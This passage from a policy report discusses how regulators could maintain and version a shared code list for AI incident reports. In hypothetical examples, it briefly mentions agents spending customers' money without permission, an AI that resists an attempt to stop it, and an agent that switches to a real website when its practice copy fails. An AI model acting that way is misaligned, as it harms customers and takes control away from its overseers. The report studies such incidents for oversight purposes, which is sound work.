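Companies could reasonably supply facts such as dates, the model's version and the stage of development, while the authority chooses the codes for harm, behaviour and cause. A central team would then recode a sample from every authority, using redacted texts if necessary. If California and the EU code 4 of 20 shared cases differently, the team can correct the definition before the disagreement makes one place look safer than the other in the statistics.

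### Adding categories and reading "other"

Suppose coders give the behaviour code "other wrong output or action" to 4 of 40 reports in one year and 12 of 40 in the next. The explanations they write when they use this code should show whether the increase comes from a new kind of failure, a new law that brings in different events, or hurried coding. If 8 of the 12 reports involve agents that spent a customer's money without permission, the list probably needs a code for that.

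The code "outside this taxonomy" also keeps a rise in irrelevant reports from looking like a gap in the list. Lambros and Wilson's models had a similar option, "out of scope".

OWASP's 2026 list offers a good way to try out new categories. Its working group considered 20 entries. Ten were on the previous list, and six were new candidates that the group tracked but did not add. The remaining four were narrower risks, whose incidents it counted towards a broader entry. Coders of AI reports could similarly record a candidate code beside the official one for a year. The maintainer would adopt the candidate if it appeared in, say, five reports and two coders applied it consistently. An urgent new danger could justify a special release, as COVID-19 did for MedDRA.

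### Recoding old reports

Applying new categories to old reports takes work but keeps the totals comparable. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* describes converting data from older statin trials, which was coded in many formats, into MedDRA so that researchers could analyse adverse events across all the trials. Mylius gives recoding old datasets as a main reason for building an automatic tool.

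Even a routine MedDRA update can interrupt a trend. Schroll and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions in which 38 of 436 lowest level terms, or 9%, moved to a different preferred term or organ class.

When a category changes, the common record should keep the old code, add the new one and give the version of each. Suppose version 2 splits "loss of control" into "exceeded its limits" and "resisted an attempt to stop it". Coders reread the 30 old reports with that code and find 21 of the first kind, 6 of the second and 3 that are too vague to classify. Those 3 keep only the old, broader code. An analyst can then count the two new codes in the older reports, or merge them to continue the original series.

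The maintainer should also allow for late reports. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. If a new version takes effect in January, many reports that arrive that spring will describe events from the previous year. Coders should use the new version for all of them, because using two versions at once would make mistakes more likely.

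### Stable categories or current ones

Revising the categories every year would obscure trends, which take several years to see with 40 reports a year. Coders also need time to learn definitions, and each change requires a new agreement test. A company that dislikes its figures could also lobby for a revision so that new figures can't be compared with earlier ones.

But if categories never change, they gradually stop fitting new incidents, like the pre-transformer taxonomy that Sidhu and colleagues describe. Gaps can appear quickly. *When AI Fails, What Works?* applied a taxonomy of responses to newer incidents, and 9,629 of the 23,994 labels it assigned described responses that the original categories had missed.

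The conflict is smaller if some fields change more often than others. People can be injured, deceived or discriminated against by any technology, so the harm codes should stay fixed for many years. The system behaviour codes will need occasional additions. Contributing factors depend most on how developers build AI, so maintainers could revise the codes below the three broad ones every year. They should avoid naming categories after current techniques. "Prompt injection" may mean little in ten years, so "attack by an outsider" is a better name.

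### Who should maintain the list

Somebody has to approve these changes. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) assigns laws and policies to governments and multilateral organisations, and standards and assessment procedures to standards bodies. A shared code list belongs partly to both groups because it is a technical standard that has to follow the wording of laws. The main candidates for approving changes are the OECD, a standards body such as ISO, and a joint group of the regulators that receive the reports.

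| | OECD | Standards body | Joint group of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Can recommend shared definitions, but cannot change a law's form | Can publish a standard that laws may adopt | Members could put the codes on their own forms, within their legal powers |
| Access to confidential reports | No clear right under any of the three laws | No clear right under any of the three laws | Each member has its own reports, but California's law does not mention sharing with other states or foreign governments |
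| Record | Published definitions in 2024 and the framework in 2025; its own monitor departs from the framework's code lists | Work on AI incident standards has begun at ETSI and ISO | No such group appears to exist for AI; financial authorities designed FIRE in 18 months |

The OECD could start maintaining the categories soonest because it already has a published list and governments to consult. Paeth and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database also plans to align its "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". But a maintainer that never reads the reports will learn about bad categories late, and mostly from press coverage.

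A standards body would bring an established procedure and technical experts. Companies often take part in writing standards, which helps with practical details but gives them influence over codes that may embarrass them. Formal standards also tend to change slowly, which would suit the harm codes better than the contributing factors.

A joint group of regulators seems the best long-term choice, because its members would see where the codes fail and could change their own forms. It would have to overcome divisions even within the EU, where reports go to different authorities and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, no rule requires anyone to consolidate them. It would also need a small permanent staff, like the contractor that maintains MedDRA, because regulators who meet twice a year cannot answer coders' questions every week.

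Until such a group exists, the OECD could publish the list and number its versions, and the regulators could send the OECD short, anonymous descriptions of the cases their coders could not agree on. A description could be as short as "an agent used a real website after its practice copy failed to load; is this loss of control?" That is enough to improve a definition and reveals much less than the full report.
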